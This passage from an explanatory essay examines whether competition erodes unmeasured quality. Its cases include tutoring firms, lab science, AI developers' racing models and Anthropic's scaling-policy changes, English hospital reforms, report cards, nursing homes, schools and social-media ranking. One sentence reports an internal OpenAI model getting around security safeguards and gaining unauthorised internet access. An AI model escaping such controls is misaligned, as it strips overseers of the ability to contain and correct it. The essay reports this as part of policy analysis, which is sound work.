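share = 1 / (1 + exp(k × gap))

Here, k is how strongly parents respond to the gap. The firm's share falls from 50% to 37% at k = 1, and to 6% at k = 5. If both firms had corrected, there would be no gap, each would keep half the market, and every child would get tutoring worth 4.47.

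This is a collective action problem, because a firm that wants customers does better with the old split whatever its rival does. Even if the two firms agreed to correct together, and competition law allowed it, either could take 63% of the market at k = 1 by quietly returning to the old split. Correcting alone also does little for children overall, since most of them end up at the other firm. At k = 5, it raises average true value across the market only from 3.72 to 3.77.

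The firm could take a smaller step, however, and small steps turn out to be cheap:

| Corrector's measured and unmeasured work | True value | Share at k = 1 | Share at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.62 and 0.38 (no change) | 3.72 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 and 1 | 4.00 | 49% | 47% |
| 8 and 2 | 4.24 | 47% | 36% |
| 7 and 3 | 4.38 | 44% | 24% |
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 37% | 6% |

By moving to one unit of unmeasured work, the firm achieves more than a third of the possible gain and loses three points of market share, even when parents are very sensitive. It started at the split that maximises perceived quality, and a small move away from a maximum changes little. The firm therefore loses much more market share in the last steps of a correction than in the first ones. A firm that says it can do nothing alone is probably exaggerating, at least in a market like this one.

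### Selection without intent

A small disadvantage can still matter if it lasts for years. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that managers face too much uncertainty to know which choices will maximise profit, but that markets select among firms anyway, because firms that happen to make a profit survive and are copied while the rest close. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, without knowing their plans.

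Selection worked in much the same way in the *Proxyeconomics* simulation, where agents with poor proxy scores dropped out. But Alchian's firms need only a positive profit to survive, not the largest one. Where profits are comfortable, firms with quite different habits can last a long time.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates this kind of selection among 100 laboratories. One in ten of the hypotheses the labs test is true, and the labs start with a false positive rate of 5%. A lab that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but finishes fewer studies, and labs gain mainly by publishing positive results. At each step an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of a lab that has published a lot, with small random changes. No lab cheats or deliberately cuts corners, but effort falls over the generations until most positive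 findings are false.

Smaldino and McElreath also let the labs in their simulation repeat each other's studies and penalised those whose findings failed. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, because a lab could publish many weak results before anyone checked one. This counts against relying on continual correction, since studies were actually checked and the penalties could be heavy. But they assumed that a lab's survival depends on how much it publishes, and the simulation can't show how closely real universities follow that rule.

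### Races to map proteins

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition lowers quality in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets much of the credit. Spending longer refining a structure improves it but raises the risk of coming second.

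Hill and Stein used three of the archive's objective measures of each structure's quality: how fine the detail is, how well the structure fits data that the team set aside while building it, and how much of the protein chain sits in physically implausible positions. To identify which projects would attract rivals, they used facts available before each project began to predict how many citations the structure would earn, and treated that prediction as its scientific potential.

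Protein structures with more potential attracted more competing teams, which finished them faster and at lower quality. The lower quality could be because important proteins are harder to map, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, large publicly funded teams whose job is to map many proteins and who have less to gain from publishing first. Among these groups, the link between potential and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the link. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

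Unlike parents, who can't see curiosity, other biologists could look up these quality scores. Making quality visible therefore isn't always enough when most of the reward goes to something else, in this case being first. The racers also overestimated the penalty for coming second, which added to the pressure to rush. *Scooped!*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, found that teams that lost a race got about 20% fewer citations than the winners, while the biologists surveyed expected a larger penalty.

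### A model of a race between AI developers

The head of the tutoring firm loses nothing personally when children get bored. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the racers would suffer from their own carelessness. Several teams try to be first to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

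Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. If it chose a higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity doubles the safety level and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

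Armstrong and colleagues found that learning more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there is total enmity between two teams, and μ, the importance of capability relative to safety, is 1. The average chance of disaster is then 67% if the teams know each other's capability, and 50% if neither knows any capability, including its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, the chances are 83% and 80%. Danger falls as μ rises, because a typical lead is then larger. At μ = 2 with two teams, the chances are 42% with full information and zero with none.

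These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, safety work only slows a developer down, and no government or customer can intervene. Real AI developers sell to the same customers at the same time, and some safety work makes their products more useful. But the formula Δ/e still gives a reason to watch how far ahead the leading developer is, since that limits how cautious it can be without being overtaken.

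### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made a promise that did not depend on its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy as setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

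Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

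Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post explaining the new version. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had also moved slowly and was prioritising competitiveness. And some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for any company alone. RAND, a research organisation, described its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

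Competition explains only some of this. A monopolist couldn't meet an impossible security standard either, and it would have just as much trouble with ambiguous tests. The post also contains evidence that careful firms can do a good deal alone. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, largely to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and reported doing so unilaterally and at reasonable cost. This fits the pattern in the tutoring table, where the first steps are cheap. Anthropic's worry is about the later steps.

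Anthropic replaced the old promise with competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to meet a standard only if rivals also meet it or are too far behind to matter. These commitments appear in an appendix. The two strongest apply to "highly capable" models, which cross a threshold for automating AI research, for example by doubling the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
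- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue the same about its own, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay as needed to do so.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is the case where a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay in that case, but does not promise one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

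The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It keeps the paragraph about a careful developer pausing while others race ahead, including the statement that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because it expected competition to make the promise too burdensome or self-defeating, before competition had done so. People who fear the fourth link can take this as evidence that firms retreat well before competition hurts them. Hill and Stein's biologists give a reason to ask whether Anthropic's expectation was accurate.

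A defender could answer that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little, and that changing it openly in advance is better than breaking it in a crisis. Critics can reply that an unconditional promise is most useful in a crisis, because it gives rivals some assurance that they can slow down without being overtaken. Both arguments have some force, but the critics' argument depends on rivals believing the promise, and it was harder for them to believe it when Anthropic could rewrite it at any time.

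In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

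OpenAI's clause sets a fixed standard that loosens after a rival acts, whereas Anthropic's strongest commitments apply only when rivals are careful or far behind. If every developer adopted and honoured OpenAI's clause, standards could not keep falling, because each developer would have to stay above the standards of the rival it was reacting to. They could still settle just above those of the least careful developer.

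### Slowing down anyway

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on which its strongest conditional commitments depend. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. It's hard to see how either of its two commitments to delay would apply, because rivals were close behind and nobody had shown that all of them could contain catastrophic risk.

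Anthropic still chose to delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

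OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurt them competitively.

These delays are good evidence against the strongest form of the fourth link, that a developer that corrects alone cannot survive, but they are short. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, is trying a 14-day wait. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about an experiment, but we would also expect it if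 correcting jointly put each company at less of a disadvantage than correcting alone.

Anthropic said in June that it would not go further because a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without giving the world a chance to deliberate (Quartz, 2026). It argued that several leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other, since training runs are easy to hide and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. OpenAI also opposed leaving the matter to individual companies, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

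Amodei does think one company can change the incentives of the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Here competition for staff raises standards, whereas in the bonus race that Bénabou and Tirole modelled it lowers them. This can work only for practices that recruits know and care about, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring.

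Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic pulls other companies' safety standards upwards but doubts that this justifies the faster race it causes. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and doing so speeds up everyone else. If Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the race speeds up and the resulting standards still won't protect the world. Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's admission that companies that are not in the lead can have this influence to some extent.

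Competition also makes it harder for outsiders to check who is being careful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a sound reason, but conditional promises depend on whether rivals can see each other's evidence.

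### Which firms can afford it, and for how long

Whether a firm survives correcting alone depends on its financial slack. Suppose each of the two tutoring firms has £10 million in annual revenue when it holds half the market, £9 million in annual costs that it can't cut quickly, and £6 million in savings. If one moves to the even split at k = 1, its revenue falls to about £7.4 million, and its savings last a little under four years. At k = 5, they last about nine months. If the firm takes only the small step to one unit of unmeasured work, it still makes a profit of nearly £0.4 million a year even at k = 5, and can continue indefinitely.

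Investors can take that option away. If they insist on the old profit of £1 million, the firm has to reverse even the small step, although it was never in danger of closing. If they expect profit to grow, even £1 million is too little. A growth target commits the firm in advance to keeping as profit money it could have spent on unmeasured work.

Anthropic had a lot of slack by ordinary standards when it filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If it kept growing at that rate and all the growth came from new models, delaying those models by six weeks would reduce later revenue by about 16%, or nearly $4 billion in the next quarter, which is 3% of its cash. A six-month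 delay would reduce revenue by more than 50%.

But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times the cash it held. It needs a great deal of growth to pay those bills, so it can withstand a delay of weeks much more easily than one of years. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow that work.

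Anthropic's ownership structure partly protects it from impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors can't easily vote to end a delay, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock.

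On 30 November, however, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Investors may have thought that a safer model would be worth more, that six weeks hardly mattered, or that Congress might now slow down Anthropic's rivals as well. One morning's price isn't enough to tell which, and it came too early to reflect whether any customers would leave for a competitor with a newer model.

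## What hospital, nursing-home and school report cards did

England has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results, which makes it the closest thing to a test of the claim that competition erodes unmeasured goods. Both times, the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), which is free to patients, paid for nearly all hospital care. Researchers could also track deaths after heart attacks, whether or not anyone used those figures to choose a hospital.

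A hospital or school can raise its published score by improving its care or teaching overall, by shifting effort away from work the score leaves out, or by gaming the measure, and the score alone doesn't show which it did. Shifting effort helps people in one way and hurts them in another. Gaming raises the score without improving care or teaching.

### Competition on price in the 1990s

From 1991, local health authorities bought care for their residents from hospitals that competed for contracts. *Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018) notes that the contracts set prices and volumes but generally left out quality, apart from waiting times. Nobody published figures comparing hospitals' quality, and heart-attack death rates came out only in 1999.

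The government promoted competition between hospitals until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) used these changes to separate the effect of competition from other differences between areas. It compared hospitals that had many rivals within a 30-minute drive with hospitals that had few, and checked whether the gap in results changed with the policy.

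Where hospitals had more rivals, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. In the working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the higher death rates linked to competition more than offset the improvement from new medical technology.

Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut aspects of quality that buyers couldn't see in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see. The theory of diverted effort predicts this, although nobody observed managers moving staff or money from the unseen aspects of care to shortening waits. Heart-attack patients also arrive as emergencies and rarely choose their hospital. Hospitals may have improved planned operations, which could win them contracts, so Propper and colleagues accepted that overall quality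 could have risen.

This market's large effect is also a little surprising. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) describes an evaluation by Julian Le Grand and colleagues that found remarkably little measurable change from the reform. Le Grand's team blamed weak incentives and tight constraints. For example, hospitals had to avoid deficits but could not keep a surplus.

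### Competition at fixed prices after 2006

In 2006, the government gave patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals. By then it also set the price of almost every treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform covered all of them, but a hospital with no rivals nearby faced little pressure from it, so they tested whether results improved more where patients had alternatives. They measured market concentration by adding up the squares of hospitals' market shares, which gives the highest value where one hospital treats everybody. Good hospitals attract patients from further away, which can distort this index, so they calculated it from where patients would be expected to go, based mainly on distance, rather than where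 they went.

A 10% fall in market concentration was associated with a 2.5% fall in the heart-attack death rate, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2%. A fall of one standard deviation, about 41%, was associated with a reduction of 1.3 points. Deaths from other causes also fell, though by a smaller proportion. Patients went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same test on 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

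Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, reached a similar result using individual patient records from 2002 to 2008. After the reform, heart-attack death rates fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger.

Gaming is an unlikely explanation. Ambulances took heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, which could not turn away the sickest to protect its figures. A hospital could have lowered its death count by discharging dying patients early, but Gaynor and colleagues got a similar result when they included deaths after discharge.

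The doubts are mostly about why competition for planned surgery would help people who have heart attacks. Both Gaynor and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues, assumed that competition improves management across the hospital. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, found little research on how this would work. The case for using heart-attack deaths to judge a whole hospital rested largely on unexplained correlations. Bevan and Skellern thought it equally plausible that competing for planned surgery would distract managers from emergencies. They considered the studies rigorous, but took them mainly as evidence that patient choice had not harmed the rest of the hospital.

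A national programme to improve heart care was also under way, and people credited it with large reductions in deaths. When Gaynor and colleagues left out heart attacks, they still found an effect on other deaths. When they allowed for the programme's main treatments, the estimated benefit of competition grew, because the use of clot-dissolving drugs had increased mostly in rural areas, where hospitals had fewer rivals.

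More detailed data weakened the heart-attack result. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, studied patients aged 35 to 74 from 2002 to 2010. They adjusted for the type of heart attack, since death rates ranged from about 3% to 10% between types, and for changes over time in how patients' characteristics affected their risk. They estimated that the reform lowered the heart-attack death rate by 0.18 percentage points at a hospital with an average number of rivals. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56, so the data are consistent with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or some harm. They also found no clear effect on stroke deaths, but the death rate after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5%.

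### What happened to the patients who could choose

Care got worse for some of the patients hospitals were competing for, those who needed planned operations. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, measured the share of patients readmitted as emergencies within 28 days of discharge. At a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised this share by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.7%, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.7%. Waiting times at hospitals with more rivals also grew relative to those at hospitals with fewer. Heart bypass patients saw no clear change.

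The results for hips suggest that hospitals diverted effort from planned operations to emergencies. Surgeons usually treat a broken hip by replacing it, and the same department, often with the same staff, also does planned hip replacements. Competition reduced deaths among emergency patients but increased readmissions among patients who had planned replacements. The government's website for patients began publishing hospitals' death rates in 2007, and Moscelli and colleagues suggest that patients who could not judge planned surgery may have relied on these rates, which would have given managers a reason to concentrate on emergencies.

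Hospitals may also have had too little to gain from improving planned surgery. Moscelli and colleagues roughly estimate that hospitals lost £485 on each hip replacement and £750 on each knee replacement in 2009–11. A hospital that loses money on every patient has a reason to let quality slip, because worse care sends patients elsewhere. But hospitals also lost £370 on each bypass operation without any detectable decline in quality, so the losses probably aren't the full explanation.

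Black (2014), in *How useful is competition in improving hospital performance?*, describes a study that found competition had no significant effect on patients' own reports of their health after hip replacements at 337 hospitals in 2010–11. Black, who co-edited the journal that published the study, thought that earlier research had relied too much on administrative records and had overestimated the benefits of competition. But the study covered only one year, so it couldn't show whether the hospitals with more rivals had improved since 2006.

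Moscelli and colleagues think the lives saved in emergency care probably outweighed the harm from extra readmissions. If so, competition after 2006 improved hospital care on balance but made some of it worse.

### Why the second reform did better

The two reforms differed in several ways that could explain why heart-attack deaths rose with competition in the 1990s and fell, or at least didn't rise, after 2006:

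| | 1991–97 | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated | Fixed by the government |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with advice from family doctors |
| Published information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, infections and death rates, among others |
| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best-performing hospitals could keep them |
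| NHS funding | Limited growth | Growth of about 5% a year for most of the decade |

Fixed prices have the most support from economic theory, as long as the price covers the cost of treating one more patient. The losses on hip and knee replacements suggest that the government sometimes set prices below that cost.

Better information probably mattered less than the table suggests, at least at first. Bevan and Skellern cite research showing that patients made little use of the published figures and relied on their own experience and their family doctors, who also lacked reliable data on quality. Yet Gaynor and colleagues found that hospitals with the lowest death rates in 2003 gained more patients over the next four years than those with the highest. Family doctors refer many patients for the same operation, so they may have learned which hospitals did well without official statistics.

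A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gives another reason to think prices mattered. It covers 2005–06, when the government already fixed prices for planned care but few patients had a formal choice of hospital. An extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and lowered heart-attack death rates by 9.5%. To rule out reverse causation, Bloom and colleagues relied on governments' reluctance to close hospitals in marginal constituencies, which leaves more rivals there. Bevan and Skellern point out that hospitals safe from closure may do better because they are more stable.

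Propper (2018) concludes that researchers can't yet say how much each part of the reform contributed. Copying only one part, such as publishing more information, may therefore not produce the same result.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

A report card, a published score that lets people compare providers, can change which patients a provider accepts. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and each surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient could see risks that the adjustment missed, and could easily protect their score by refusing that patient.

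In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this by comparing elderly heart attack patients in the two states with report cards to those in other states, before and after the report cards appeared. They tracked everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, because surgeons can improve the average result of their operations by choosing healthier patients, but this can't improve the average result for all heart attack patients.

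After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients. Some of the sorting was useful, because very ill patients became more likely to have surgery at teaching hospitals, which may suit difficult cases better. But total spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

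A surgeon who games a death rate by refusing a risky patient may deprive that patient of an operation they need, whereas a false entry in a record misleads the people who read it.

Later evidence is more encouraging. A 2014 study by Chou and colleagues, cited by Moscelli and colleagues, found that report cards reduced deaths among more severely ill bypass patients in areas where hospitals faced more competition. Surgeons may have run out of easy ways to select patients, or hospitals may have needed time to improve. A report card's effects in its first few years may be a poor guide to its later effects.

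### Nursing homes

In 2002, the US government began publishing quality measures for nearly all of the country's nursing homes. The measures covered only some aspects of care, so researchers could check what happened to the rest.

In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing-home care improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. We would expect this if homes moved staff time towards whatever the government reported. Families who read the government's website would have seen only the improvement.

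Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, found that for people recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay, both published and unpublished measures of care improved on average. The unpublished measures improved most at homes that scored well on the published ones or had improved a lot on them. At low-scoring homes, the unpublished measures stayed the same or got worse.

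Both findings can be right, since Werner and colleagues looked at a particular group of patients and the studies used different measures. The split between homes also makes sense. A well-run home might respond to a poor pain score by training its nurses better, which also improves much of its other care. A struggling home may have no one to spare for training, and might manage only to move a nurse from one task to another. If so, report cards harm unmeasured care most in the homes where care is already worst.

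Nursing homes also supply much of the data behind their own ratings. In *Assessing Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare*, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) checked these data against hospital bills. They identified about 150,000 falls that seriously injured residents, of which the homes had reported only 57.5%. Some of the missing falls may be due to careless record-keeping rather than deliberate gaming, but the effect on competition is much the same, because a home that reports every fall looks more dangerous than one that doesn't.

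Inspectors can see things that a home would not report about itself, but they visit only about once a year. Chen and Dillender (2025) found that nursing homes' improvements around an inspection vanished afterwards. Residents may well have had better care for a while, so this isn't quite falsifying a record. But the inspection rating then reflects the home at its best, and families use it to choose where someone will live all year. Reviews on sites such as Yelp come from people who see the home on ordinary days.

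### Schools

Most research on school scores is about pressure from governments, which can close a school or replace its staff, rather than competition for pupils. It still shows how people act when their jobs depend on a published score.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms in Chicago's public schools each year, and that it became more common when the city attached more weight to the tests. To detect altered answers, they searched test results for unlikely patterns, such as many children in a class giving the same run of answers to hard questions, and for large jumps in a class's scores that disappeared the next year.

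In 2002, Chicago let Jacob and Levitt test their method for detecting cheating by retesting more than 100 classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected. Classes that had made equally large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains. A second test was needed to tell which gains came from cheating and which came from good teaching.

A badly designed score can also leave some children worse off than they need to be, even when teachers respond to it honestly. Under the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002, a school's rating depended on how many pupils passed a test, so a school improved its rating by helping a child just below the pass mark to get over it, but usually not by helping a child who was far below. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared pupils in Chicago who took the tests before and after the rules changed.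 Scores rose for children in the middle of the range but not for those at the bottom, and the results for the top were mixed. An earlier city-wide reform that also relied on pass marks had produced a similar pattern.

The children in the middle probably did learn more, so a school that concentrated on them wasn't simply gaming the ratings. But the school's average and pass rate could both rise while its weakest pupils gained nothing. A rating based on every child's progress would weaken the incentive to concentrate on the middle, and a government can impose one on all schools at once, so that no school has to fall behind by changing first.

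The best evidence on whether higher test scores do pupils lasting good comes from Texas. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed pupils from the state's high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. When a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils did better on the state tests, were later more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned more at age 25. Schools were not rated on their pupils' later earnings, so this is strong evidence that pressure to raise a measured result can improve an unmeasured one.

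Schools trying to move up to a better rating had very different results. Their pupils had no overall gain, and those with low scores later had less education and much lower earnings. These schools had placed more low-scoring pupils in special education, where their scores did not count towards the rating. The same state, tests and ratings therefore produced real improvement in some schools and harmful gaming in others. A school close to the lowest rating may have had too many weak pupils to exempt them all, so it had to teach them, whereas a school close to a higher rating could reach it by exempting a few.

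Competition for pupils would reward good teaching if parents chose the schools that taught best. In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2020), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues tested whether parents do this in New York City, where families rank high schools and a central system assigns places. They estimated how much each school improved its pupils' results, including graduation and college attendance, after adjusting for differences between pupils when they arrived, and compared these estimates with the families' rankings.

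Families preferred schools with high-achieving pupils. Those schools were somewhat more effective on average, so families' choices favoured effective schools to some extent. But among schools with similar pupils, families did not prefer the more effective ones. They may care more about classmates than about teaching, or they may be unable to see which schools teach well. Either way, a New York school could expect few extra applicants from improving its teaching and many from attracting stronger pupils.

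## Social platforms competing on engagement

Companies that run social platforms constantly measure what their users do, though users rarely see a score like those published for schools and nursing homes. Facebook and Instagram (both owned by Meta), YouTube, TikTok and Twitter (now X) are free to use and make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their owners rely on engagement metrics, which are counts of use such as clicks, time spent or daily active users. It is much harder to measure whether people are glad afterwards that they spent the time.

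### How a feed is ranked

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so software decides which to show first. It predicts how likely each user is to click on a post, like it, reply to it or keep watching it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how platforms combine these predictions, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on published and leaked company documents. The core of a typical system is a weighted sum, such as

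score = a × chance of a like + b × chance of a reply + c × expected minutes of watching

Real systems often have hundreds of further terms. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a minute of watching 2 points, and engineers are considering whether to raise the value of a reply from 10 points to 30. With some invented predictions, the scores are:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 30 |
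|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Political quarrel | 5% | 6% | 0.2 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| Video on mending a bicycle | 5% | 1% | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.95 |

The higher weight moves the quarrel to the top of the feed, although nobody at the company set out to promote quarrels.

Engineers choose between weights by running A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new weights while everyone else keeps the old ones. Companies typically run these tests for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. They also withhold a team's changes from a holdback group, typically for six to twelve months, and compare that group with users who have the changes.

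Ranking by predicted engagement increases use. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months their time on the apps fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But the chronological feeds weren't clearly better for users. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal ranking also demotes low-quality posts.

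### Attempts to rank for something else

YouTube used to rank videos by clicks, which rewards a misleading title as much as a good video. In 2012 it began ranking them by both clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but user retention rose in the long run.

People can also spend a long time watching something they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers what they thought of a video, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in its ranking. Survey answers are a rough guide, because people rarely give less than four out of five. In one survey, YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering choices up to "absolutely outstanding". The answers are also hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

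Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. But Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking keeps people coming back, and they gave no figure for how much YouTube gained or lost by using its surveys.

In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments. In a holdback test, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The results collected by Cunningham and colleagues don't show how much the change reduced Facebook use.

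By 2021 Facebook had stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had described a similar problem in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Other platforms use signals beyond engagement. LinkedIn, whose staff wrote the paper with colleagues from Pinterest and several universities, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

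### How much of the gap is short-sightedness

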